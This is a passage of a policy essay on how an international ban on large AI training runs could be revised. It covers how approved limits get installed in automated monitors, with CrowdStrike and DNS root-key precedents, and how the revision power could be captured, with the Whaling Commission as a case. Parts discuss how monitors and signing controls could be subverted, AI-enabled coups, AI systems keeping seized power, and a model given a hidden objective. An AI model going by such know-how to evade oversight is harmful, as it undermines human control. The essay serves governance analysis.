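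The short notice would weaken any voting rule, since a government that lost a vote could leave before the next yearly conference. MIRI's longer period and the surrender of chips make leaving a poor alternative to accepting the result, but they may also deter countries from joining. Finke assumes that members can't switch off one another's chips and that damage to reputation is the main penalty for breaking the agreement. Under those conditions, a treaty that is too hard to leave may lead governments to violate it. An automated monitor that could stop training in every member country would make violations harder, so longer notice would be easier to enforce.

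His plan separates loosening a limit from routinely updating it. Both MIRI drafts give the two tasks to the same people under the same voting rule. His plan also lets states choose the organisation's members before anyone knows which country would gain most from a higher limit. That advantage would shrink as members' terms ended, because governments would know more about whose laboratories stood to benefit when they appointed replacements.

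## Putting an approved change into the monitor

The draft treaties deal mainly with who may approve a change, and they rely on people to carry it out. With an automated monitor, engineers would have to turn each approved change into software, test it, collect signatures and install it. Anyone involved in these steps could alter what the monitor stops. Past worldwide updates to security software and the internet's domain name system show some of what can go wrong.

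Suppose a council decides that on 1 March the limit for a training run will drop from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, and that fine-tuning will count toward the total.

### Translating the decision into a rule

To apply the new limit, the monitor needs a method of counting operations. Suppose it multiplies the number of chips by their top speed and by the hours they run. Chips rarely work at top speed, and if a developer's chips average 40% of it, the monitor counts 2.5 operations for each one performed. It then stops the run after 4 × 10²² FLOP of actual computation. By choosing this formula, the engineer has tightened the limit by as much as ten months of algorithmic progress would justify at the threefold yearly rate.

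The clause on fine-tuning leaves more for the engineer to decide. If one company publishes a model and another fine-tunes it, the clause doesn't specify which company's total increases. The decision also leaves open what happens to runs already under way on 1 March. The software has to do something in each case, so whoever writes it has to interpret the decision.

The council could reduce this power by voting on examples together with the text, perhaps forty invented runs, each marked "stop" or "allow". Diplomats could understand these examples without knowing how to read code. Forty examples won't cover every case, but they would leave the engineers less discretion than the text alone.

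### A definition learned in training or read at run time

A monitor that has to recognise a prohibited training method from a developer's code can't do so by counting alone, and would probably need an AI model. Engineers could define the method for that model in either of two ways.

Engineers could train a classifier to apply the new definition. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy and a classifier learns to tell them apart without seeing the policy. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, also from 2025, start from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model generates examples from the list, and engineers train the classifier on them. Under both methods, changing the definition requires new examples and retraining, and the people who choose the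 examples can shift the boundary between what is permitted and what is forbidden.

The alternative is a written policy that the model reads each time it makes a judgement. OpenAI released two models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. Each takes a policy and a piece of text, reasons about how the policy applies, and classifies the text. A developer changes the definition by editing the policy.

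OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well this worked. In the hardest test, the model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right under all of them. The other two tests use F1, which combines the share of flags that were correct with the share of offending messages the model caught.

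| Model | Right under every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal tool) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (without the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% understates the model's accuracy on each policy. If a test used five policies and the model's errors were independent, being right 86% of the time on each would give about the same result. An F1 score of 83% is still poor for a monitor that stops work automatically. If precision and recall are equal, the model misses 17% of what it should flag, and 17% of its flags are mistakes. These tests used chat messages, and newer models may do better, so the results don't show how well a model would judge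 training code.

OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform a model that reads the policy. So drafters may have to choose between accuracy and speed of revision.

If the monitor reads a written policy, an emergency order could take effect within minutes, which is useful after a sudden algorithmic advance. A careless or dishonest edit would take effect just as fast. Retraining a classifier takes longer and involves more people, any of whom might object. But the change is harder to check, because nobody can see what is different by reading the classifier's parameters, while anyone can compare two versions of a text. A written policy would therefore need a compulsory delay before any loosening, and a trained classifier would need more testing.

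OpenAI writes that when it launches a new model, it often starts with stricter policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. A company can do this because it controls both the policy and the tool. If a monitor's operators did the same, they would loosen the treaty's rules without a vote.

Many systems would combine the two designs, because reasoning about a policy takes a lot of computation. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computation on it. In areas such as biology, the company first uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, and Safety Reasoner reviews only that. In a monitor built this way, the first filter would contain part of the definition. If the council extended the written policy to a new method, the change would have no effect until engineers also retrained the filter to pass such cases on.

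### Testing the rule on past cases

Before installing a new rule, engineers can apply the old and new versions to the same past runs and list every run whose result changes. Suppose the monitor's records hold 2,000 runs, and the council's decision should change 60 of them from "allow" to "stop." If 75 change, somebody has to explain the other 15.

Whoever chooses the test cases can leave out those that would reveal a difference. For example, a version of the monitor that fails to count fine-tuning would pass if no test case included a fine-tuned model. Old cases also have labels based on earlier rules. When OpenAI used its 2022 moderation set, it had to adapt one of its policies to account for later changes. Under a treaty, the person who relabels old cases after a revision decides what the revision means.

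Tests can miss an error in a new rule, as they did at the security company CrowdStrike. Its Falcon software runs on customers' computers, looks for signs of attack, and regularly receives new detection rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one new type of rule had 21 fields, but the software on the computers supplied only 20 values. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never looked for the missing value during testing.

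On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that needed a specific 21st value. The software on customers' computers supplied only 20, so it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. A separate program had checked the rule beforehand, but it also assumed there would be 21 values. Two checks give little extra protection if they share an assumption. A treaty could have a second team, from another country, choose its own test cases and run them on the actual monitor.

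### Approval by several key-holders

Once the rule passes its tests, the monitor must verify that the right people approved it. Engineers can set the monitor to reject any file without enough cryptographic signatures, and they can divide control of the signing key among several people.

No one person can use the internet's root key. The Domain Name System translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and the root zone is the top of that directory. The root key, held in secure hardware modules, signs the other keys that let computers check whether an answer is genuine. IANA's *KSK Key Management Policy v3.8* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate a module that holds a working key. The officers must come from separate organisations that are not affiliated with ICANN (the non-profit that coordinates the system), its affiliate PTI, or Verisign, which maintains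 the root zone. New keys can be created only at ceremonies planned in advance.

With a quorum of three out of seven, any three officers can activate the key, and five would have to stay away to prevent it. Raising the quorum to five would reverse those numbers. The present rule makes it easier to keep the system running but protects less well against collusion. A monitor could require three signatures to tighten a rule and five to loosen one. This is simple when the change is to a number, since software can check whether 10²³ is lower than 10²⁴. It is much harder for a reworded policy, which may tighten the rules in some cases and loosen them in others.

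A signature proves that someone approved a file but doesn't prove that the file matches the council's decision. Each key-holder would need independent engineers to build the file from its published source and confirm that the result is identical. The treaty should also limit the grounds for refusing to sign. Otherwise the key-holders could veto the council's decisions, a power that no member state gave them.

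The people needed to install an approved change may be unable to meet. IANA's *KSK Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure v3.8* (2025) has separate plans for missing officers, a compromised key and a lost key. Such procedures do get used, as when the pandemic forced the DNS root's operators to let officers attend ceremonies remotely. A monitor's backup procedure would be another way to change the definition of what is prohibited, so it needs rules as strict as those for the main procedure.

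### Replacing the root key

ICANN planned to replace the root key for the first time in October 2017. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) says a new reporting feature suggested that some resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, didn't yet have the new key. The data were noisy, and some reports contradicted each other. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers and operators who hadn't prepared.

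The replacement took place on 11 October 2018. ICANN's *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps* reports that far fewer users had problems than anyone had expected. The delay may have been unnecessary, or it may be why the change went well. A monitor's engineers could give equally honest reasons for postponing a tighter limit while the old one became more outdated. A treaty could let them delay installation for a few weeks and require a council vote for any longer delay.

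ICANN meant to replace the key every three years, but the next replacement came eight years later. The pandemic interrupted the ceremonies in 2021. In 2023 the operators generated a new key but had to retire it because the manufacturer was ending support for the modules that held it. They generated another in 2024 and published it in January 2025. Most resolvers automatically accept a new key after verifying it for 30 days. After about 500 days, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had the 2024 key.

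The root zone switched to the new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain-name registry, relays ICANN's announcement from four days later that the change had gone as planned. ICANN had received reports of affected systems, however, and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

A new limit on training wouldn't have to take this long, because the existing key-holders could sign it. Changing which keys the machines accept is the slow part. About 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still keep the original 2010 key, which ICANN revoked in 2019. After a treaty replaced its key-holders, somebody would have to check that every part of the monitor had stopped accepting the old keys.

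### Signatures that the chip itself checks

A monitor could also enforce its rules inside the AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each powerful chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, this processor would watch every instruction and data transfer, and could prove that the chip had stayed within agreed limits without revealing the developer's work. It could count FLOP or restrict the size of a dataset. The hardware is still a concept. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers both building it into new chips and adding it to existing ones.

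The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules can change after the chip leaves the factory. Several countries are meant to rely on the same hardware, and the simplest way for them to share control of updates would be to store each country's public key in the second processor and have it reject new rules without enough matching signatures. Requiring both an American and a Chinese signature would build the two vetoes in MIRI's November draft into the chip.

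The same processor could enforce restrictions on an emergency power. It could accept a new limit from the Director-General acting alone only if it is lower than the current one, which would rule out the emergency loosenings that both MIRI drafts allow. With a reliable clock, it could also return to the old limit after 30 days unless the countries' signatures arrive.

If chips enforce the ban, whoever loads the first set of public keys at the factory decides who can ever change the rules. Each chip performs only a small part of a large run, so the chips would have to add up their counts. The rule for deciding which chips belong to the same run would then be part of the definition, and it should need the same signatures as the limit.

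### Releasing the change in stages

CrowdStrike released its faulty rule at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices, according to a Microsoft figure reported in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but the failures disrupted hospitals and airlines. Withdrawing the rule didn't repair machines that were already restarting repeatedly. About 99% of the Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the release.

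CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that the company released its main software in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone. It didn't do this for detection rules, which it classed as configuration data and needed to send out quickly, and one of those rules crashed 8.5 million machines. If CrowdStrike had sent the rule to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company has since added stages for detection rules, with a pause after each. A monitor's engineers would also be tempted to treat a detection threshold as mere data and skip the slow procedure.

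Staged release works well for errors that people notice. A hospital will complain within minutes if a new rule wrongly stops its computers. But nobody has a reason to complain when the rule wrongly lets a prohibited run continue, so the engineers may assume the rule is working. Inspectors would therefore have to start declared test runs above the new limit at each stage and confirm that the monitor stops them.

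The order of release also matters politically, because developers in a country that gets a loosened rule two weeks before the others have a head start. Choosing the first sites at random from all member countries would be fairer. CrowdStrike also gave customers more control over when they install new detection rules. That is sensible for a product, but under a treaty it would let a member postpone a tightened rule it had voted against.

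### The public log and the way back

A public log would let outsiders check what the monitor is enforcing. Each entry could contain the council's decision, the installed rule, the test results, the signatures and the time of release. Some details, such as a description of a new training method, may be too dangerous to publish. The log could instead show a cryptographic fingerprint of the file containing them, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Governments could check the fingerprint against the file in their own part of the monitor. Officials who decide what to withhold could still hide a change in meaning from everyone except those governments.

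For the root key, IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists published rules that a policy authority reviews every year. One rule requires operations on the private key to remain traceable. IANA (2026) reported the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. Such an audit shows that the operators followed their controls, but a monitor would need a separate review to check that its rules meant what the council had intended, which the audit wouldn't show.

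Engineers also need a way to restore the earlier version, and someone has to decide when to use it. Before the 2018 key change, the internet community set a threshold for reversing it, which meant nobody would have to argue about it during a crisis. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reports that the problems were far below that threshold.

Going back from 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP because of a software fault would loosen the ban. An operator who disliked the new limit could exaggerate a fault to have it reversed. The treaty could separate the software from the limit, so that engineers may restore the previous version of the program while keeping the current limit. If the limit itself is at fault, they could suspend it for the affected users, such as hospitals, until the council meets.

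### When a model upgrade changes the definition

A monitor might also read the treaty itself instead of a policy written by engineers. Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi proposed something related in a 2025 working paper on "treaty-following AI". As *Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes them, these are AI agents that generally obey their principals but refuse actions that would violate a designated treaty. Before acting, the agent runs a reasoning loop to consider whether its goals and actions are lawful under the text. A monitor would apply the treaty to other people's conduct rather than its own, so a misreading would affect someone who had never chosen the model.

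In this design, the model interprets the treaty, so no engineer has to translate it. When the operators switch to a newer model, some verdicts change even though the treaty's text doesn't. Suppose the old and new models each judge 95% of 10,000 past cases correctly. If they make their mistakes on different cases, they disagree on 1,000 cases, and comparing their accuracy scores wouldn't reveal this. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models, for example, have the same F1 score on the 2022 moderation set but may have flagged different messages.

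The upgrade would therefore change the definition without a vote, even if everyone regarded it as maintenance. States could prevent this by naming the exact model in the definition and treating its replacement as a revision. The council would receive a list of the cases whose verdicts change and vote on whether to accept the changes. It could allow minor repairs without a vote if they changed no verdicts on a test set that included invented cases about new methods as well as old ones.

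*Mind The Gap* criticises the proposal for neglecting that such models are probabilistic. The same model can give different answers to the same question, so even a fixed model might stop a run one day and allow it the next. Operators could ask it several times and send split results to a human panel. The model's written reasoning is only a partial check. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include policy language that doesn't match the policy it received, so an inspector may read a convincing explanation based on a rule that nobody adopted.

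The model also can't stay frozen forever. The hardware that runs it will lose its manufacturer's support, as the root key's modules did in 2023, and a newer model may be much better at recognising prohibited training. If the council can't agree on a replacement by then, the treaty needs a rule that applies until it does. For example, human inspectors could decide the cases on which the old and new models disagree.

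## How the power to revise can be captured, and what limits it

Signatures, tests and logs help ensure that the monitor enforces what the council decided, but they don't stop somebody from bribing, threatening or misleading the council. A government that wants a forbidden training run could use these methods to get the council to approve it through the proper procedure, and every signature would be genuine.

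### A test for capture

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines capture as a process in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly gets the rules that govern it to serve its own interests at the public's expense. People often call a regulator captured simply because its decisions please the industry, but this definition requires more evidence. Anyone who alleges capture should first say what the public interest requires, in terms that critics could show to be wrong. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the move.

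Suppose the council raises the limit from 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and one company gains more than any other. That gives the company a motive but doesn't prove capture. An investigator would have to show that models trained at the new limit exceed the capability the treaty forbids, and that the company or its government paid, threatened or misled the members who voted for the change. The accusation fails if tests show the larger models are harmless, even if the company lobbied hard for the change.

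Such accusations are sometimes wrong. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, which regulated American broadcasting, refused to open more frequencies to radio stations. Scholars often cited this as a classic case of capture because existing stations gained from the scarcity. But *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, reports that a later study found no sign that broadcasters had tried to exert improper influence. Every major interest group, including listeners, had supported the decision. The large American share of the methyl bromide exemptions is likewise a reason to investigate, but it does not prove capture.

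The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the test for capture exceptionally demanding, because it is hard to say what the public interest is. Engstrom (2013) notes that people can present virtually any policy as serving it. An AI treaty can reduce this difficulty by naming the capability it is meant to prevent. Capture then means using the power to revise in order to serve one party's interest against that purpose.

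Proof of intent may come too late, after somebody has trained the forbidden model. Yackee's *Reconsidering Agency Capture During Regulatory Policymaking* (2013) uses a looser definition, under which an agency is captured when outsiders control its decisions. Signs of such control could serve as an early warning. A treaty might require the full test, including proof of intent, before removing an official, but let its routine safeguards operate without any proof of capture.

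### What a captor might want

The most obvious aim of capture is to loosen the ban for insiders, through an exemption, a higher limit or a narrower rule for counting computation. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for weakening rules to benefit an industry. They think it is now probably more common than the kind earlier scholars worried about, in which established firms use regulation to keep competitors out.

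Under an AI ban, that older kind of capture would mean tightening the rules against rivals. A company that already owns the strongest lawful model could press for a lower limit so that nobody could train a better one. This is harder to recognise than corrosive capture because the company would appear to support the ban.

A captor may also want to block a needed change, as Russia reportedly did with additions to the Wassenaar list. An unrevised ban weakens as algorithms improve, so a country that wants a weaker ban only has to keep the council from acting. But inaction is weak evidence of capture, because, as Carpenter and Moss point out, a rule may also survive through inertia, cumbersome institutions or broad public support.

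Finally, a captor can control what evidence the council members see, or who gets to vote, without influencing the members directly. Moss and Carpenter describe work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty on fields so complex that regulators need the industry's specialised information. Decisions in such fields may favour the industry even when the regulators are honest. James Kwak, a legal scholar, adds that officials who deal constantly with an industry can come to see its problems as the industry does. An AI authority would be open to both influences if most of the people who understand large training runs worked for the companies it restrained.

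### How many members a captor needs

Suppose a council has *N* members, all of them vote, and a change needs *q* votes. A captor who starts with no supporters must win over *q* members to pass a change. Blocking a change takes *N* − *q* + 1 members, because that leaves at most *q* − 1 votes in favor. The two numbers add up to *N* + 1.

Under majority rule, someone trying to capture a 15-member council must control 8 members to pass a change and 8 to block one. Under a two-thirds rule, the numbers are 10 and 6, and under unanimity they are 15 and 1. Each extra vote that a treaty requires for a change means that a captor needs one more member to pass it and one fewer to block it.

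The formula counts members but doesn't measure how hard they are to win over. A captor who starts with five sympathetic governments needs only three more for a majority, and some votes are much easier to win than others. The formula also applies only if one rule covers every change. The table shows what happens if tightening and loosening need different numbers of votes, or if two chambers must agree.

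| Rule for 15 members | Captured members needed to pass a loosening | To block a tightening | To pass a tightening | To block a loosening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority for every change | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two thirds for every change | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Unanimity for every change | 15 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| 8 votes to tighten, 10 to loosen | 10 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 6 votes to tighten, 10 to loosen | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
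| Majorities in chambers of 5 and 10 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 3 |

Requiring 10 votes to loosen the ban but 8 to tighten it protects less than it seems to. Someone who controls 8 members can't raise the limit but can block every attempt to lower it. With algorithmic progress at threefold a year, blocking for about two years has the same effect as raising the limit tenfold.

To close that route, the treaty must also make tightening easier. If 6 votes can tighten the ban and 10 are needed to loosen it, a captor who wants a weaker ban needs 10 members, whether to loosen it or to block a tightening. But a captor who wants a stricter ban now needs only 6 to lower the limit and keep others from raising it again. In general, if *t* votes can tighten and *N* + 1 − *t* can loosen, weakening the ban takes *N* + 1 − *t* captured members and tightening it takes *t*, which again add up to *N* + 1. Changing the number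 of votes can therefore make one kind of capture harder only by making the other easier.

Two chambers do worse on this count. Suppose the five leading AI countries vote in one chamber and ten others in the second, and a change needs a majority in each. A captor must win 3 + 6 = 9 members to pass a change, one more than under a simple majority of all 15, but only 3 of the leading five to block one. Two chambers make more sense if they are vulnerable to different pressures. For example, a donor that can buy a government's vote with aid might have no influence over a chamber of scientists.

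### The fight over the Whaling Commission

Members of the International Whaling Commission have fought over one ban for more than forty years, and the Commission has records of their votes. The Commission sets its limits on whaling in a schedule, which the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) describes as part of the treaty. Each member has one vote. The official American text of the Convention requires three quarters of the members voting to change the schedule, and a simple majority for most other decisions.

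The whaling treaty also limits the changes a majority may make. Changes must be based on scientific findings and may not give a quota to a particular factory ship or land station (Overheid.nl, *Verdrag tot regeling van de walvisvangst*, 1946). An AI treaty could similarly prohibit exemptions that name a beneficiary, though a skilled drafter might get around this by describing a project that only one company has.

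A government that loses a vote can object, normally within 90 days. A notice reproduced in the University of Oregon's *Amendments To The Schedule To The Above-Mentioned Convention* shows that when Australia objected to a clause on sperm whales in 1951, that clause was delayed another 90 days while the other changes took effect. Japan and the Soviet Union objected to a change in 1971, and it bound every member except them, according to the United Nations treaty series.

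*Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015) is the main source for this history of the Commission. Within three years of its founding, the Commission had ten members, all with commercial whaling interests. Membership grew rapidly from 1976 to 1982, and most of the newcomers were wealthy countries that did no commercial whaling. In 1982 the enlarged Commission adopted a moratorium on all commercial whaling. It took effect in 1986 and was meant to last five years, but in 1990 the members extended it indefinitely.

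Until 1982, the three-quarters rule, which Dippel mistakenly gives as two thirds, let whaling countries block a moratorium with just over a quarter of the votes. After that, the same share was enough for their opponents to keep the moratorium in place. If all 70 members had voted in 2006, lifting it would have taken 53 votes, so 18 members could have prevented that.

Both sides of the whaling dispute recruited countries to the International Whaling Commission, whose membership rose from 40 in 1991 to 70 in 2006. By then it included landlocked countries on both sides, such as Mongolia, which supported Japan, and Switzerland, which opposed it. Critics regularly accused Japan of buying votes with aid. British diplomats reportedly persuaded many governments to join the opponents of whaling, though without offering aid in exchange. In 2006 the pro-whaling side won a simple-majority vote on the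 St Kitts Declaration, which called the debate unscientific but did not change any catch limits.

Japan's bloc never came near the majority it needed to lift the moratorium, and a model in Dippel's appendix helps explain why recruiting members was a slow way to reach it. If a change needs a share *k* of the votes, converting one opponent helps as much as recruiting 1/(1 − *k*) new members, which is four when the threshold is three quarters. Suppose 30 members support a change and 30 oppose it. The supporters can reach three quarters by converting 15 opponents, persuading 20 not to vote, or recruiting 60 new members. Recruits are more useful to a side that only needs a simple majority or wants to keep a blocking quarter.

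Whether anyone captured the Commission depends on what the treaty is for. Its preamble states the aim of conserving whales and "thus" making possible the orderly development of the whaling industry. Whaling countries can argue that members who reject all commercial whaling turned the Commission against its own purpose. Their opponents can answer that the industry has no future unless the whales recover first. Under the Carpenter and Moss test, each side could accuse the other of capture and point to some evidence of deliberate action. An AI treaty meant both to prevent superintelligence and to promote innovation would invite the same argument.

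### Did Japan buy votes?

Dippel tested the accusation against Japan. He classified a country as pro-whaling in any year when it agreed with Japan on more than 75% of proposals. The main donors never switched sides. Britain, for example, voted with Japan on only 4 of 163 proposals. So when a poor country began to vote with Japan, he could compare the change in its aid from Japan with the change in its aid from Britain, France and the United States. If the country's own circumstances had caused the change in Japanese aid, aid from the other three donors would probably have changed in much the same way.

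Japanese aid did not rise in the years before a country joined Japan's bloc. It was about $9 per person higher one year after the country joined, and about $18 per person higher from the second year on. For an island of 100,000 people, $18 per person comes to $1.8 million a year. At the 2025 prices MIRI's drafters assumed, that would buy about 58 H100 chips.

Aid from the three opposing donors fell by about $15 to $19 per person, but the decline had begun roughly three years before the country changed sides. When Dippel accounted for that earlier trend, the further drop disappeared in his full sample, though not in a narrower comparison of Commission members. So his evidence that Japan rewarded votes is stronger than his evidence that the opposing donors punished them.

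This evidence still doesn't prove that the money changed any votes. A government might have joined Japan's side for its own reasons and received a reward later, and the figures would look the same if it had been secretly promised money before the vote. A few small Caribbean islands, including Dominica and Grenada, also had a large influence on the results, and many countries joined so late that the data cover only a year or two afterwards. Dippel repeated two earlier studies, including Miller and Dolsak's *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (2007), and found that their results didn't survive standard statistical checks.

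He concludes that counting votes by country may be a poor way to make international decisions, and prefers double majorities that also take account of population. Those would make small islands' votes less worth buying, but would also make it easier for large countries to block decisions.

An elected council removes the incentive to recruit new members but not the incentive to buy votes. *The Dirty Work-Hypothesis* (Dreher, Lang and colleagues, 2019) uses UN Security Council votes from 1960 to 2015 and finds that American allies received more aid from Washington when they voted with it. *Governments use international organizations to hide contentious foreign policies*, a summary from The Journal of Politics, reports that this pattern did not hold for more hostile countries. The researchers argue that governments the public distrusts receive favours through bodies such as the International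 Monetary Fund instead.

The council in MIRI's book draft has the same mix of seats, and six votes could be enough to change its limit. Auditors who looked only for direct aid to the elected members could miss a payment made through an international lender.

### What control of a monitor would be worth

Whaling matters little to Japan's economy, yet the Commission's votes seem to have been worth paying for. Control over who may build advanced AI could be worth far more.

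*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, examines how one person or a small group could seize a country using AI systems that outperform the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse to help. AI systems loyal to one person could replace them. Even if they weren't replaced, a few people with exclusive access to the best systems would have a large advantage over everyone who might resist.

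The report lists ways a leading AI project could extend its lead, including lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their training runs. Whoever captured the power to revise the ban could lawfully restrict competitors and stop their training runs. Suppose the council lowers the general limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP and exempts one "safety project" up to 10²⁶. That project may then use 10,000 times as much computation as anyone else, and the monitor will stop anyone who tries to catch up.

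Whoever captures the power to revise the ban might not need to hold it for long. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone will produce three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates. The true figure could be much lower. If he is roughly right, a council that reviewed exemptions once a year could discover the abuse only after the exempt project had gained a decisive lead.

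If the monitor covered only training, rivals would keep their existing models, and the captor would still have to turn a technical lead into political control. A ban that worked as intended would also keep everyone from building the systems that make such a coup possible, so the danger comes from a ban that stops everyone but the captor. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public is still better off with the captured rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better off with no rule or a completely new one. An AI ban with a few generous exemptions might be only weakly captured, but a ban that exempted one project nobody else could inspect could easily be worse than no ban.

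In the online discussion *AI-enabled coups*, one reader suggested that leaders who fear a coup might install their own allies to supervise AI laboratories. A government could likewise take over the body that revises the ban in the name of protecting it. The reply was that any one faction is unlikely to win, so most would do better to join forces against any coup. That works only if the factions see the danger before one of them is far ahead.

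Another reader argued that preventing coups might do harm if a human takeover would be only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and would end the race that makes an AI takeover likely. A defender of the report answered that anyone attempting such a coup would have to trust AI systems with enormous power, which those systems could then easily keep. Some safeguards, such as checking an AI for hidden loyalties, help against both dangers, but one that hampered legitimate control of AI might make a coup less likely and an AI takeover more likely.

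### What the safeguards prevent and what they cost

If separate offices propose, advise on, decide and install revisions, anyone trying to capture the process must win over several of them. Moss and Carpenter cite an economic argument that separate regulators are harder for industry to collude with because each holds only part of the information. They also warn, drawing on McCarty, that dividing the work can backfire in very complex fields. If only a few dozen available experts understand large training runs, four offices may each have too few of them and depend more on the companies.

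The separation can also exist only on paper. If all four offices use the same company's AI model to draft and check their work, a hidden loyalty in that model could influence every step. Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and want different human teams to keep control of different stages of AI development even after AI could do all the work. These measures would make an authority slower and more expensive to run, but without them the formal separation might offer little protection.

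Delay gives other people time to notice a suspicious decision. A 90-day wait before the ban is loosened would postpone some useful work, but it would let outside experts test the claim that the larger models are safe. The same wait before the ban is tightened would weaken it. Delay helps only if somebody can act during it, as governments can by objecting during the Whaling Commission's 90 days. An AI treaty could let any five of 15 members demand a second vote, so that whoever had captured the first vote would have to hold their coalition together for three months under scrutiny.

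Published reasons make that scrutiny easier. Steven Croley, a legal scholar whom Moss and Carpenter discuss, argues that American rules requiring agencies to announce proposals and accept comments help weaker groups most, since industry can watch an agency closely anyway. But a clever official can write respectable reasons for a captured decision. The treaty should therefore require reasons that others can check, such as a prediction of how models at the new limit will score on named tests. If some details are too dangerous to publish, the authority could, as Davidson and colleagues advise, give the full version to several trusted bodies and have independent auditors check that each deletion is justified.

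Publishing how each member voted makes it easier for someone buying votes to confirm that a government voted as promised. Secret ballots make this harder, Dippel explains, but they also protect the government from its own citizens. Japan proposed secret ballots at every Whaling Commission meeting from 2001 to 2006, and Dippel cites a poll suggesting that whaling had little public support in most of the countries that voted for it. Open votes are probably better for an AI council whose members answer to voters and a free press, but they help less where a government has no reason to fear either.

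Independent reviewers can catch a captured decision after the council has approved it. Elizabeth Magill, another contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, values courts for this but notes that they act only once a rule exists and someone entitled to sue does. When a council loosens an AI ban, there may be no identifiable victim until a dangerous model exists. A treaty could let any member challenge a loosening, which would then be suspended until the reviewers ruled.

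Courts are less useful against a council that does nothing. The White House has an office that reviews regulations from many American agencies, and Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz think it is hard to capture because it doesn't specialise in one industry. They want it to examine agencies' failures to act as well as their rules. A similar reviewer could ask why an AI council had left an outdated limit in place. But if reviewers could also suspend tighter limits, anyone trying to capture the process would have one more place to block them.

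Anyone who reviews an AI monitor should be independent and able to inspect how engineers trained it. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden objective in an AI model. Teams that could examine the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. But giving reviewers this access would let more people hold sensitive information, which any of them could leak or sell.

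Expiry dates on exemptions make capture harder to sustain. If an exemption lapses after a year, those who benefit from it must win another vote to keep it. Expiry dates on prohibitions would instead help those trying to weaken the ban, since six members of a 15-member council could block renewal of a sound limit under a two-thirds rule. Frequent renewals also give lobbyists more occasions to influence the authority.

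The right to withdraw or object protects a country from a majority that wants to use the ban against it. Norway objected to the whaling moratorium and still hunts whales commercially. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Whales outside those hunts remained protected, but a single country that opted out of an AI ban could train the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

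Penalizing withdrawal closes that gap but gives the majority more power that it could abuse. Dippel reports that the United States had threatened to bar Japan from American fishing grounds to make it accept the moratorium, and he suggests that similar pressure kept countries in the Commission for years. If a departing country must give up its monitored chips, as under MIRI's November draft, the other safeguards have to be stronger, because a country that lost an unfair vote would have no good way to leave.

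### Could easy tightening make the ban permanent and too strict?

Several of these choices make it easier to tighten the ban than to loosen it, and critics can object that such a ban would only get stricter. If 6 of 15 members can tighten it but 10 must agree to loosen it, six countries whose companies own the best lawful models could lower the limit each year until nobody could compete with them. The other nine would be one vote short of reversing any of these changes.

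Officials might go along with keeping a ban in place because the public will blame them for a disaster but may never learn of a medicine that nobody developed. The whaling moratorium was planned for five years and has now been in force for forty.

The usual reply is that states can lift a mistaken restriction but can't undo the release of a dangerous model. That justifies accepting some excess strictness for a time, but not a rule that lets the six who made the mistake stop everyone else from correcting it.

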